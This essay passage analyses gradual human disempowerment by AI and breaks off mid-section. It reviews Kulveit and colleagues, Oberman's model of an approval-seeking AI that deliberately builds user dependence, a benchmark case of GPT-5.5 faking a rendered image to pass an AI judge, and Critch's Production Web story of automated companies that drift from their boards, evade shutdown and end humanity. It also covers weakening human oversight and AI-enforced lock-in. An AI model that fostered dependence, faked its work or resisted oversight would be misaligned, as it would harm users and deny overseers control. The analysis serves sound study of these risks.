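Governments need their citizens for money, force and judgment. Citizens pay taxes, so a government has a reason to keep them productive. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and officials can use discretion when a law would be cruel or absurd in a particular case. The historian Charles Tilly argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive to their people. Kulveit and colleagues add that South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under autocratic governments, which they think helped both countries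 become democracies two generations later.

A government could come to need people much less. It could tax AI companies, use autonomous weapons and automated surveillance, and let AI interpret its laws. Elections might continue, but ministers could rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to word them. The government could evict a whole district without needing hundreds of officers willing to carry out the order. Citizens have always had revolt as a last resort, but the government might be able to predict a protest and stop it before it began.

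Strong defenses would have mixed effects on this process. Fear of falling behind other states is one reason Kulveit and colleagues give for governments to automate, and a country safe from invasion would have less to fear. But the risk of hacking is a good reason to leave important decisions to people, and a government whose computers were almost impossible to break into might hand more of those decisions to AI.

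### Culture

An idea or a custom survives only if people keep repeating it. Some harmful ideas spread, but those that ruin a community tend to disappear with it. Kulveit and colleagues think this has limited how harmful a culture can become. Once AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read much of what circulates, an ideology could persist even if it has few human followers or does them no good.

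Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, is an early but partial example of a culture that doesn't need people. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in models from other companies. The example is only partial because the harm was small and people made Sydney famous.

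Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment in culture with the Indigenous peoples of North America. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and share it more widely, yet their cultures have little influence on the countries around them. Human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position. Kulveit and colleagues concede that this is not obviously bad in itself, but worry that people would find it harder to change direction if the culture around them became harmful.

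### How losses spread

These systems may not keep one another in check. If companies replace their workers, for example, voters can ask the government to step in, but companies can influence the government too. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same. As workers lost income, they would also have less money to spend on opposing these companies.

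A solution that works can create a new weakness. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen a generous income. This prevents hunger, but citizens now depend on the government for income, and the government no longer depends on their taxes. If a later government cuts the payments, people without jobs can't threaten to strike. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, since the payments protect people only as long as the state remains accountable to them. The payments could still be good policy, and giving people shares in the companies might make them less dependent on any one government.

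Kulveit and colleagues say that the links between these systems operate regardless of human values. If so, they should be able to spread recovery as well as decline. For example, a popular movement could win an election, and the new government could pass laws restoring workers' bargaining power. The argument for decline therefore depends on a steady pressure toward automation in every system at once. Competition might create that pressure, particularly if automated companies came to trade mostly with one another, an arrangement Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell have called a production web.

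### A tax authority

This could happen inside a single institution. A hypothetical tax authority employs 4,000 auditors, who each review 250 returns a year. It buys an AI system that recommends which returns to reject, but the auditors still make the decisions. The system turns out to be better at the job than they are. After a year they accept 97 percent of its recommendations, partly because an auditor who disagrees has to write a memo and is usually wrong.

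In the third year the authority lets the AI decide simple cases by itself, and taxpayers are delighted to get refunds within minutes. Some years later the AI decides all ten million of the country's returns. The authority has not replaced the auditors who retired, and the 400 who remain can check 100,000 returns a year, or 1 percent. A random sample of that size would reveal any common mistake if the auditors knew the right answers. But most have never worked through a difficult case alone, and the tax code has become too complicated for anyone to do so, because lawmakers now draft it with AI. The auditors therefore use a second AI system to check the first.

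Then the owners of small family businesses complain that they are paying more tax than Parliament intended. Parliament can ask the AI systems whether this is true, or it can rebuild a staff of human auditors, which would take years and delay everyone's refund. Parliament still has all its legal powers, but it can no longer easily find out how the authority is applying the tax law.

No defense would have stopped any of this, because at each step security staff could have confirmed that an authorized official had approved the change, that the software was genuine and that nobody had tampered with the data.

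The authority could have kept the skill alive with only 40 auditors working without AI on one return in every thousand. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) suggests that an institution might not do even that, because visible emergencies keep drawing money and experts away from slow, preventive work until rebuilding the lost expertise costs more than anyone is willing to spend. Sahoo calls this a capacity cascade and recommends legally protected budgets and a rule that people must deliberate on certain decisions themselves.

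In a simulation, Sahoo found that weaker remedies, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions, delayed the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. These estimates have not yet been tested in any real institution. The remedy also gives some reason for hope because forty salaries are a small expense for a tax authority, and a government that understood the danger could easily afford them.

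### How reliance grows

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives a mathematical account of how such reliance might begin. In his model, one person takes advice from one AI system that can do nothing but talk. He calls the person's reliance ε, which is the share of the time that she does what the AI recommends instead of what she would have done anyway. After each round of advice, her reliance becomes

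(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the last message encouraged her to rely on the AI, and δ is how quickly the habit fades. Oberman's everyday example is a driver who starts by asking for directions, finds that they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later she can't find the way without them.

The AI in the model tries to maximize approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that makes the person more dependent. In Oberman's numerical example, the AI immediately loses 0.1 points of approval when it gives the second kind of answer, and the person moves 1 percent of the remaining way to total reliance. People who rely on the AI more also rate it more highly, so the AI gains about 0.01 points in every later round from the first such answer. If each round counts 5 percent less than the one before, the AI needs fifteen later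 rounds to make up the loss, so it encourages dependence only in conversations of at least sixteen rounds. If the relationship has no end and the person's reliance never fades, the AI encourages dependence for 64 rounds, by which time the person follows its advice nearly half the time.

This is a problem for anyone who tests an AI system only before its release. A tester could show that no single answer moves a new user very far, and every answer would still pass the test as the user's reliance grew. Oberman finds that two safeguards do better. A firm limit on reliance protects most of the person's remaining freedom of action, and regularly erasing the AI's influence (by wiping its memory, for instance) can make it pointless for the AI to build dependence. Neither safeguard undoes harm that has already happened or restores skills the person has lost through disuse.

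The model covers one person and one advisor, and assumes the AI plans ahead to win approval. Reliance can also grow without such a plan, as it did at the tax authority, where auditors came to depend on their AI because it was good at the work.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody can yet measure disempowerment directly, but several kinds of evidence bear on parts of the argument. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) measures how much paid computer work AI could take over. It uses 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the professional, and three human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

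In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a new best of 41.3 percent for that model, against 17.9 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Some of the increase from October to July came from better working conditions. In the July tests, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI system that criticized its drafts.

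Mazeika and colleagues point out that their index measures what AI can do, not how much work clients actually hand over, and that it leaves out physical work, teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client. A score of 100 percent would therefore not mean that AI could do every remote job.

In a July test that is especially relevant to the tax authority, the Center for AI Safety used an AI judge in place of human ones. The AI judge reported a success rate of 17.9 percent for GPT-5.5, compared with the human judges' 6.3 percent, and 18.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with their 8.3 percent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a finished bathroom, although its 3D model was crude. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so AI checkers can be useful, but an institution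 that relied on them alone could badly overestimate the quality of its work.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how far people let a chatbot do their thinking. They had other Claude models rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for the danger that the chatbot might give users a false picture of reality, make their moral judgments for them, or take over personal decisions and actions. Some users had Claude write every line of their romantic messages, and Claude told them how many hours to wait before replying. A few later regretted it and said the messages had not really come from them.

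Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1 percent of conversations on software development. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, such risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

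Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. In Oberman's model, an AI that encourages dependence loses some approval at first. If real users like such answers from the start, an AI trained on their ratings might learn to encourage dependence even in short conversations.

The figures mostly describe potential harm. Sharma and colleagues found clear signs that a user had acted against their own values in only 0.018 percent of conversations, though they expect many people who regret something never return to tell the chatbot. They could see only one conversation at a time, so they could not tell whether anyone's reliance was growing. Their data came from consumer chats, so it would not have included a tax authority that handed all its decisions to AI.

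For its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) now asks Claude to estimate from anonymized transcripts how much autonomy people give it. The November 2025 sample includes traffic from software that businesses and developers connect to the model. But Anthropic can't tell from a transcript whether the user could still do the task alone.

Labor's share of GDP is the statistic closest to the idea of implicit control. Kulveit and colleagues report a share of 60 percent, but that figure describes the economy before AI agents could do much paid work, so it is useful mainly as a baseline. A steady share in the next few years would not be very reassuring. In their simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while automation spreads and then collapse shortly before it is complete. A falling share would also be hard to interpret, because it can fall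 for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a few large companies gaining market power. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes.

### Past automation made people richer

Many people have predicted that machines would make workers useless, and so far they have been wrong. Power looms and washing machines took over particular tasks, people found other work, and most of their descendants became much richer. Based on this record, one would expect AI to have the same effect.

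Mazeika and colleagues reply that earlier machines could not do the new jobs that displaced workers moved into. People once worked as calculators, and when electronic calculators replaced them, they could retrain for work that the machines could not do. An AI with general abilities might learn the new work as quickly as the workers did. The quick rise in the Remote Labor Index, which covers 23 categories of work, is some evidence for this. But people may keep an advantage in the kinds of work that the index omits. If customers continue to prefer human teachers and nurses, and spend more on them as other things get cheaper, labor could keep a large share of the economy.

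The historical record also mostly concerns welfare. It gives good reason to doubt that people will become poor, but it is weaker evidence about relative disempowerment, which could happen while everyone gets richer. Some people may not mind having little influence if they live well. The risk is that they would then depend on systems that had no need to keep treating them well, and that they could do little if the treatment got worse.

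### People could notice and turn back

People can depend on AI without being disempowered. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires that people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By this standard, the tax authority's country is not permanently disempowered as long as its parliament could realistically rebuild a human staff. Much therefore depends on how hard it is to reverse the dependence, and on whether people notice the difficulty growing before it becomes too great.

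*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people could lose control in steps too subtle for them to detect until they have already given up their authority. It adds that researchers still lack a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone. Without one, it is difficult to decide in advance what counts as a warning sign.

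Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing the problem would be enough. A country that gave up some of the benefits of AI to keep its people in charge would grow more slowly than its neighbors. The strongest economies might then be those whose citizens had the least control. Strong defenses would help, because a country that no one could conquer could safely be poorer than its neighbors. But its companies would still have to compete abroad, and its citizens could see how much richer they might be.

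### People would resist

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the danger worse, and ignore the social mechanisms that could slow or reverse it. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled, which may help them organize.

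He also expects countries to differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government can control how companies use AI. He predicts a mixture of backlash, regulation and open conflict rather than one smooth decline everywhere. This could begin before AI becomes very powerful, because people act on what they expect. He calls such a break a social singularity, and thinks it could redirect or stop the development of AI.

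This criticism is fair in that Kulveit and colleagues write little about conflict. But they do describe some mechanisms, explaining why companies automate, why governments listen to taxpayers and how a loss in one system can weaken another. They also briefly consider resistance and suggest that automated surveillance could suppress it. Oberman's model adds a precise mechanism for one small part of the process.

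Jedlička's examples also suggest that timing matters. The screenwriters won limits on AI use because the studios could not make their shows without them. The Luddites had less success, and Jedlička acknowledges that the effects of such revolts were often short-lived. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so workers have the most power early on, when they have lost little and may see no reason to use it.

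Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the order it was meant to overthrow. If armed seizures of power nearly always failed, most uprisings would fail too, and the existing order could become locked in.

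## Whether obedient AI systems would keep people in control

People would have little reason to revolt against obedient AI systems. If the tax authority's software were honest, Parliament could ask it whether small businesses were paying too much and then order it to stop overcharging them. Researchers call an AI system aligned with its owner if it tries to do what the owner wants. If every system were aligned in this sense, handing work to AI might seem harmless, however much people handed over.

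Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) distinguishes between doing work and directing it, which supports this objection. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it. Carlsmith thinks that AI will eventually do almost every kind of work better and more cheaply than people. Human values could still direct that work. On this view, people could lose the implicit control that comes from being needed and still get what they want, because their AI systems would earn and spend on their behalf.

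### The Production Web

The best-known story against this view is in AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with software that reads a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can run their staff without them. Companies that refuse to use it fall behind.

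The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Together they supply materials, land, buildings and electricity, and some use robots to make almost anything. Eventually this "production web" needs nothing from any company outside it. One member builds an AI engineer that can improve the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

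Banks run by people are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they used for audits. It is hard to take the companies to court, because their products are cheap and plentiful and the legal test is harm to consumers. Even their board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are "pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs", and nobody can stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle until people die out.

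Critch and Russell (2023) retold the story with a less certain ending in *TASRA*, their classification of large-scale risks from AI. In their best case, people manage to shut the web down, but doing so causes decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. They compare the web to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate.

### The same ending with different actors

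Critch wrote several versions of the story to show how little the ending depends on who does what.

| Version | Work that AI takes over first | Banks | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Are too slow, so companies stop using them | Lose the paper trail |
| 1b | Engineering | As in 1a | As in 1a |
| 1c | Management | Some automate and keep the companies as customers | Demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies |

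In version 1c, the regulators do their job better but still fail. Countries with strict rules either relax them or fall behind economically. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments see no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Critch calls this kind of development a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends toward the same outcome no matter which people, companies or machines carry out the steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. They may take turns leading, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Changing the whole group's mind may be an easier way to keep one friend away from the restaurant than persuading that friend alone.

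In the Production Web, competitive pressure keeps automation going. If one company keeps its human managers, its customers move to a company that has automated management, and automation continues. Making a single company's AI safer, or closing that company, may therefore change very little. Critch recommends trying to weaken the competitive pressure as well as trying to make each system care about human survival.

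The three versions illustrate the idea, but they are not evidence that the process is robust in reality, because Critch chose how each one ends. They also assume companies quickly adopt whatever is most efficient. Real companies can stay inefficient for decades, and customers sometimes punish a company for replacing its staff.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who studies how to align AI systems, objected in the comments on Critch's post. He wrote that an aligned company would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as they did, but would use the proceeds for its shareholders. He asked at what point such a company would do something its shareholders did not want. If food and oxygen were running out, he argued, its AI should work as hard to secure them as it did to secure electricity. Long before that, an aligned AI chief executive could have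 explained to the board where things were heading.

Christiano thought Critch had implicitly assumed misaligned AI in his story. Critch had written that the companies' true objectives were opaque networks of parameters, tuned early on to produce good business results. This sounded to Christiano like a direct statement that the companies were not pursuing their shareholders' goals.

Critch replied by describing how a board might lose control of an AI executive that followed instructions. At first the AI meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are the ones the board would want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards fail to agree on it.

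He also objected to treating alignment as something that a system either has or lacks. 0.9999 to the power of a million is practically zero, and by analogy, a long series of slightly imperfect decisions could take a company very far from what its owners wanted. The analogy works only if the errors build up. A board that reviews the company's direction once a year can correct some of them, so how far the company drifts depends largely on whether the board keeps doing this.

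Christiano answered that Critch had described a misaligned system. The AI keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants, which Christiano considers a central example of what alignment research is supposed to prevent. The two men were therefore disagreeing partly about what "aligned" means. An AI can obey every instruction, including an instruction to stop asking, and still fail to serve the person giving the instructions.

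They also disagreed about how much it costs to keep people in charge. Christiano thought it would cost very little. Suppose most owners reinvest 99 percent of their income, while one group reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that the group's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share reinvested, the fall is closer to a third. Either way, the group would be thousands of times richer and would still own a substantial part of the economy.

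Critch accepted that supporting people would take few resources in the long run. He worried about an earlier period, when small advantages might go to whoever cared least about human control, and companies and countries would find it hard to agree on limits. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance that, during this century, two or more cultures would gradually loosen their control over AI until humanity died out. He gave a takeover by a single power at most about a 3 percent chance. These figures were personal judgments, and he said both had fallen over the previous three years.

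Critch agreed with another commenter that the story becomes much less plausible if either alignment or cooperation succeeds. He and Christiano therefore disagreed mainly about which failure would be easier to prevent. Christiano favored work on alignment, and Critch wanted more researchers to study how AI companies and countries could bargain with one another.

### The price of checking

There is some evidence that board meetings and other human checks take a lot of time and effort to do well, which would give competing companies a reason to drop them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people who supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps by themselves. Users who have to approve many requests in a row develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers may assume that an agent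 will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it has passed its tests. Supervisors also lose the skills they need to judge the work, as the tax authority's auditors did.

Much of this research concerns older kinds of automation, or relies on people's own accounts of using AI, so it can't show how quickly supervision of agents will get worse. Mitchell and colleagues also think better design could help, for example by rotating reviewers and making people stop to think at important moments. But these remedies take time and money, and competition gives companies a reason to save both.

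*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related problem, oversight saturation, in which agents act faster than people can review. It can go unnoticed until something fails, so a company may keep paying reviewers who provide very little protection. More reliable AI might not help, because reviewing is dull when errors are rare and reviewers have little reason to look hard. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites research by Bastani and Cachon (2025), which found that motivating people to supervise AI effectively becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

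### Copying the winning strategy

Christiano's confidence rests on an idea he had proposed two years earlier in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019), that people with aligned AI can copy any strategy that others use to gain influence. Suppose a ruthless investor's AI discovers that building solar farms in the desert is the quickest way to get rich. A charity's AI can build solar farms too. The investor will eventually spend the profits on a private army and the charity will spend them on hospitals, but until then both grow at the same rate. If people with good aims start with 90 percent of the world's resources, they should end up with roughly 90 percent.

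Under the assumption, people can keep their influence without working faster than machines, but they need AI that is as capable as their rivals' and that gives them what it earns. The assumption fails if an AI that serves people is much harder to build than one that simply makes money, because the charity's version would then be slower or less reliable than the money-making one.

Carlsmith lists several ways it could fail even with perfectly aligned AI:

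- The best strategy may require lying, cruelty or other acts that decent people refuse to authorize.
- People have bodies that need food, air and protection, and a rival that cares about nobody's survival can save the expense.
- Some ideas may be easier to spread than others, whatever their merits.
- A reckless competitor may move faster because it doesn't stop to ask whether it is making a mistake, or whether its successors will share its values.

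If the charity's directors insist on understanding each plan before they approve it, they also can't copy plans that are too complicated for them. They can trust their AI's judgment instead, but then they are in the same position as Critch's board.

These disadvantages do not all matter equally. Feeding people might cost a rich automated economy very little, and that cost would become a smaller share of the economy as it grew. Refusing to act without understanding could set the charity back every day. Christiano's argument is strong if the disadvantage of keeping control is small or occurs only once, but much weaker if it is large and recurring.

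Carlsmith also distinguishes failures of strategy-stealing from competition that leaves everybody worse off. In an arms race, both sides can gain from an agreement. But an agreement is no use against a competitor that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible, because that competitor gains nothing by slowing down. He calls such competitors "locusts" and thinks the only way to deal with them may be to prevent them from arising or becoming powerful, which could require a frightening amount of control. Critch's boards are closer to the arms race, since each wants the others to slow down.

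### Ten companies with obedient AI

A small example shows how much obedience can achieve when competitors all want the same thing. Ten freight companies share a booking network, and each has an AI that accepts loads and signs contracts. The AIs are honest and do what the companies' boards ask. Each company also pays people to review the contracts, and these reviewers catch errors that would otherwise spread through the network. A company that drops this review saves $10 million a year, but the errors its reviewers would have caught cost the industry $30 million a year, or $3 million per company.

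The table gives one company's yearly gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with what it would earn if all ten kept their reviewers.

| Other companies that drop review | This company keeps review | This company drops review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +7 |
| Five | −15 | −8 |
| All nine | −27 | −20 |

Dropping review leaves a company $7 million better off than keeping it, whatever the others do. If a board asks its AI which choice is more profitable, an honest AI has to recommend dropping it. All ten boards follow this advice, and each company ends up losing $20 million a year, even though every AI obeyed its board and answered truthfully.

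Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas derive the general rule in a model of layoffs. A company that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, *s*. But the worker now has less to spend, which costs all *N* companies in the market a total of ℓ, and the company bears only its own share of that loss. When automation is equally easy for every task, each company automates if

*s* > ℓ/*N*,

and this harms them all if *s* < ℓ. In the freight example, *s* is 10, ℓ is 30 and *N* is 10, so both conditions hold. With three companies or fewer, none would drop its reviewers, because each would bear at least $10 million of the damage it caused.

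Their model does not show that AI will cause such losses. If displaced workers soon found better-paid jobs, spending would rise, and companies would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, because displaced workers have usually suffered large, lasting losses of income.

Christiano could point out that an aligned AI asked a narrow question about profit would also show its board the whole table and suggest an agreement with the other nine companies. This is an advantage, because the boards would see the problem in advance and their AIs could draft the contract overnight. But each company would still gain $7 million by breaking its promise, so the agreement would need a penalty larger than that and a way to check who still employed reviewers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favor a tax equal to the harm a company does to the others, which here is $27 million. An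 ordinary tax on profits would not change any company's choice, because it would take the same proportion whether or not the company kept its reviewers.

Aligned AI therefore does not prevent the loss by itself, which supports Critch. However, the owners in the table keep their companies. They are poorer than they could have been, but they can still rehire reviewers if they find a way to act together. Suppose rebuilding the review staff would cost each company $60 million. If all ten did it, each would recover the money in three years. A company that did it alone would pay the $60 million and then lose another $7 million every year. The owners would be much worse off if they waited until they had lost the skill to check, as the tax authority did.

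Tom Davidson makes a similar point against the idea of gradual disempowerment in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that power could become concentrated among a small number of investors, executives and officials. But he asks why, if their AI was aligned, the few dozen people who control the leading companies and governments would compete so hard that they lost their own power too. The formula partly supports him, since a few large actors bear more of the damage they cause than many small ones do. They can also bargain more easily.

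One answer to Davidson is that people can keep a title after losing its power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has no say in how the government spends it. This is a poor precedent for a quiet loss of control, though, because English kings resisted losing their powers. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II was deposed. If armed seizures of power nearly always failed, the people in charge might be safer than those kings were.

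Everyone else would have less reason to feel safe. Suppose the errors in the freight network still cost $30 million for each company that drops review, but now only $5 million of this falls on the freight companies and $25 million falls on the public, as late medicines and spoiled food. If all ten drop review, each gains $5 million a year, and the public loses $250 million. The shareholders are content, so the boards have nothing to negotiate about. Christiano asks where an aligned company acts against its shareholders, and in this case it never does. It harms people who are not its shareholders, and they can stop it only through the law, by taking their business elsewhere, or by force.

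### What the defenses protect

By the end of Critch's story, force no longer works. In a faster version, automated organizations divide up the Earth and fortify their territories in case of war with one another, and the fortifications also keep people out. A less dramatic version could happen at a freight company, where the security that stops a criminal from shutting down the network would also stop an angry customer or a government inspector. If the owner would resist a shutdown, even one ordered by a parliament would count as an attack that the defenses are meant to prevent.

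Defenses can also help people stay in control. If a board wants to shut down its own AI, good security makes it harder for an intruder to block the order or forge a new one. This helps only if the board has kept the authority to give the order. If it has handed that authority to the AI to save time, the same security may prevent the board from shutting the AI down.

A government could require every large automated company to give it a way to shut the company down, and could test the shutdown regularly. Security staff would have a good reason to object, because anyone who stole the government's password could get in too. This objection is stronger the more secure a company wants to be.

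Even a working off switch would be little use if people could not live without the company. Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up defending the trees. A government that could turn off the only network delivering food to its cities would hardly dare to do so. To make a threat of shutdown believable, it would need food reserves and other suppliers, and would have to keep paying for them even while the automated network was cheaper.

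## How strong defenses can make values and power permanent

A country that is afraid to switch off its automated food network is in trouble even if the situation lasts only twenty years, and would be much worse off if it lasted thousands. No ruler, law or ideology has kept a whole society unchanged for that long, partly because rulers die and neighbors invade. Strong defenses could end the invasions, and AI could remove several other causes of change. The values and balance of power in place at the time might then persist almost indefinitely.

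### What counts as lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report for the research group Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in by how predictable the future is. They imagine an observer who has watched millions of civilizations like ours and has to forecast some feature of the long run, such as whether slavery will exist. Lock-in happens when the observer would go from quite unsure to much more confident, because only a few of the earlier possibilities remain realistic.

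Human extinction is an extreme case, since it settles nearly every question about humanity's future at once. Another of their examples is closer to the defended but undirected world. If many independent groups set off to settle space in different directions, they might never again be able to agree on common rules, which would make the lack of direction permanent.

The philosopher Toby Ord described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilization are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because whether change is possible depends on who could make it. A dictator, for example, might be able to free his subjects but certain never to do so. The researchers acknowledge that their own definition also has a weakness, because it treats a society that rashly fixes its first idea of how to live the same as one that has thought for centuries, is unlikely to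 change its mind, and would still listen to a good argument.

### How an institution could last

Finnveden and colleagues argue that human-level AI (AGI) would make it possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years. Its builders would have to preserve the goal exactly, create AI systems that carry it out faithfully, and protect those systems from disruption.

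Preserving the goal is mostly a matter of storing data. Writing preserves goals badly because readers can't ask the writers new questions, such as what the people who wrote the Bible think of gene editing. But an institution could discuss thousands of hard cases with an AI, store that AI, and consult it centuries later. Computers occasionally corrupt stored data, so the institution would keep several copies and use the version that most of them share. If each copy of a digit has a 1 percent chance of changing in a year, the majority of three copies will be wrong about that digit about once in 3,400 years, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. This assumes that errors are independent and that somebody repairs the damaged copies every year. Keeping copies on different continents would also protect the data from a fire or an earthquake.

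It is harder to create AI systems that carry out the goal faithfully. Human officials also pursue status and comfort, but designers might be able to build an AI that pursues only the institution's goal, and test it in thousands of simulated crises. Researchers do not yet know how to do this reliably. Even if they succeed, the AI's goals may slowly change as it learns about the world. For important decisions, the institution could therefore start up fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently, and let them discuss the case and vote. It could forbid any argument that kept unsettling the copies, and if it were determined enough to prevent change, it could stop philosophy and science altogether.

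Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this step than about the other two, but they think it is probably achievable with enough time and effort. If nobody achieves it, they expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up in charge, an outcome that could be just as lasting.

The remaining task is to prevent disruption. AI systems with their own power supply could survive the years of darkness after an asteroid impact. People are a more obvious threat, but an institution with overwhelming economic and military power could assign a loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware that could perhaps do as much computation as a human brain, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall. They doubt that an institution would need to watch everyone this closely.

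### A constitution enforced by AI

The philosopher William MacAskill gives an example of such an institution in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A country, company or alliance dominates the world militarily and wants its constitution to last forever. It could do the following:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give this AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI might run the country itself, or every military and police AI might obey the constitution, refer unclear cases to the AGI, and watch for anyone trying to build disloyal machines.
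3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no one can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the AI systems enforcing the constitution still have the goals they started with.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what the US Constitution means. Following the drafters' intent could go wrong if, for example, a constitution defines a person as a living human being and two hundred years later most citizens come to believe that some digital minds deserve rights. The AI would correctly tell them that the drafters did not mean to include digital minds. The citizens could still change the definition if the constitution let a majority amend it, and the AI would enforce the amendment just as faithfully. Otherwise, they would have no way to change it.

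MacAskill begins with a dominant power because it has no rivals who could overturn its system. But he adds that an ordinary country could set up the same system within its own borders. The system would last if the country later came to dominate the world, or if it could keep its share of global power. In a defense-dominant world, many countries might be able to keep their share.

### The end of conquest

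Wars have cut short many regimes that were meant to last. Finnveden and colleagues mention Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which fell after twelve years, and the Aztec empire, which had existed for about a century when Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, an essay on the least developed part of his argument about AI, Holden Karnofsky gives several reasons why past emperors and dictators could not keep their societies unchanged. They died, new generations replaced old ones, natural disasters struck, and governments knew little about what most of their subjects were doing. Karnofsky thinks technology could greatly weaken all of these causes of change. He considers another cause, attack from outside, the hardest to remove, because rival governments would have advanced technology too. Defensive hardening would remove this cause if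 it succeeded.

MacAskill counts defense-dominance among the causes of lock-in because it could end conquest. As long as states conquer one another, power keeps changing hands, and who held it at first gradually stops mattering. If conquest ends, each state can keep what it has, and the initial distribution of territory and resources may last.

Strong defenses would protect bad governments as well as good ones. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of well over a million people in Cambodia before the Vietnamese army drove them from power in January 1979. With strong enough defenses, they could have stayed in power, and Cambodians would have found it no easier to remove them from within. As Finnveden and colleagues point out, many revolts succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside, and loyal AI soldiers would do neither.

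### Ten powers over a thousand years

A simple calculation shows how much the end of conquest could matter. If a regime has a probability *p* of falling in each decade, its chance of lasting *n* decades is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose the world has ten great powers, each with a 2 percent chance of falling per decade. Each then has about a 13 percent chance of lasting a thousand years (0.98^100), so on average only 1.3 of the ten will survive. If the chance of falling is 0.02 percent per decade, an average of 9.8 will survive, and there is an 82 percent chance that all ten will.

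The table gives the average number of survivors over longer periods as well.

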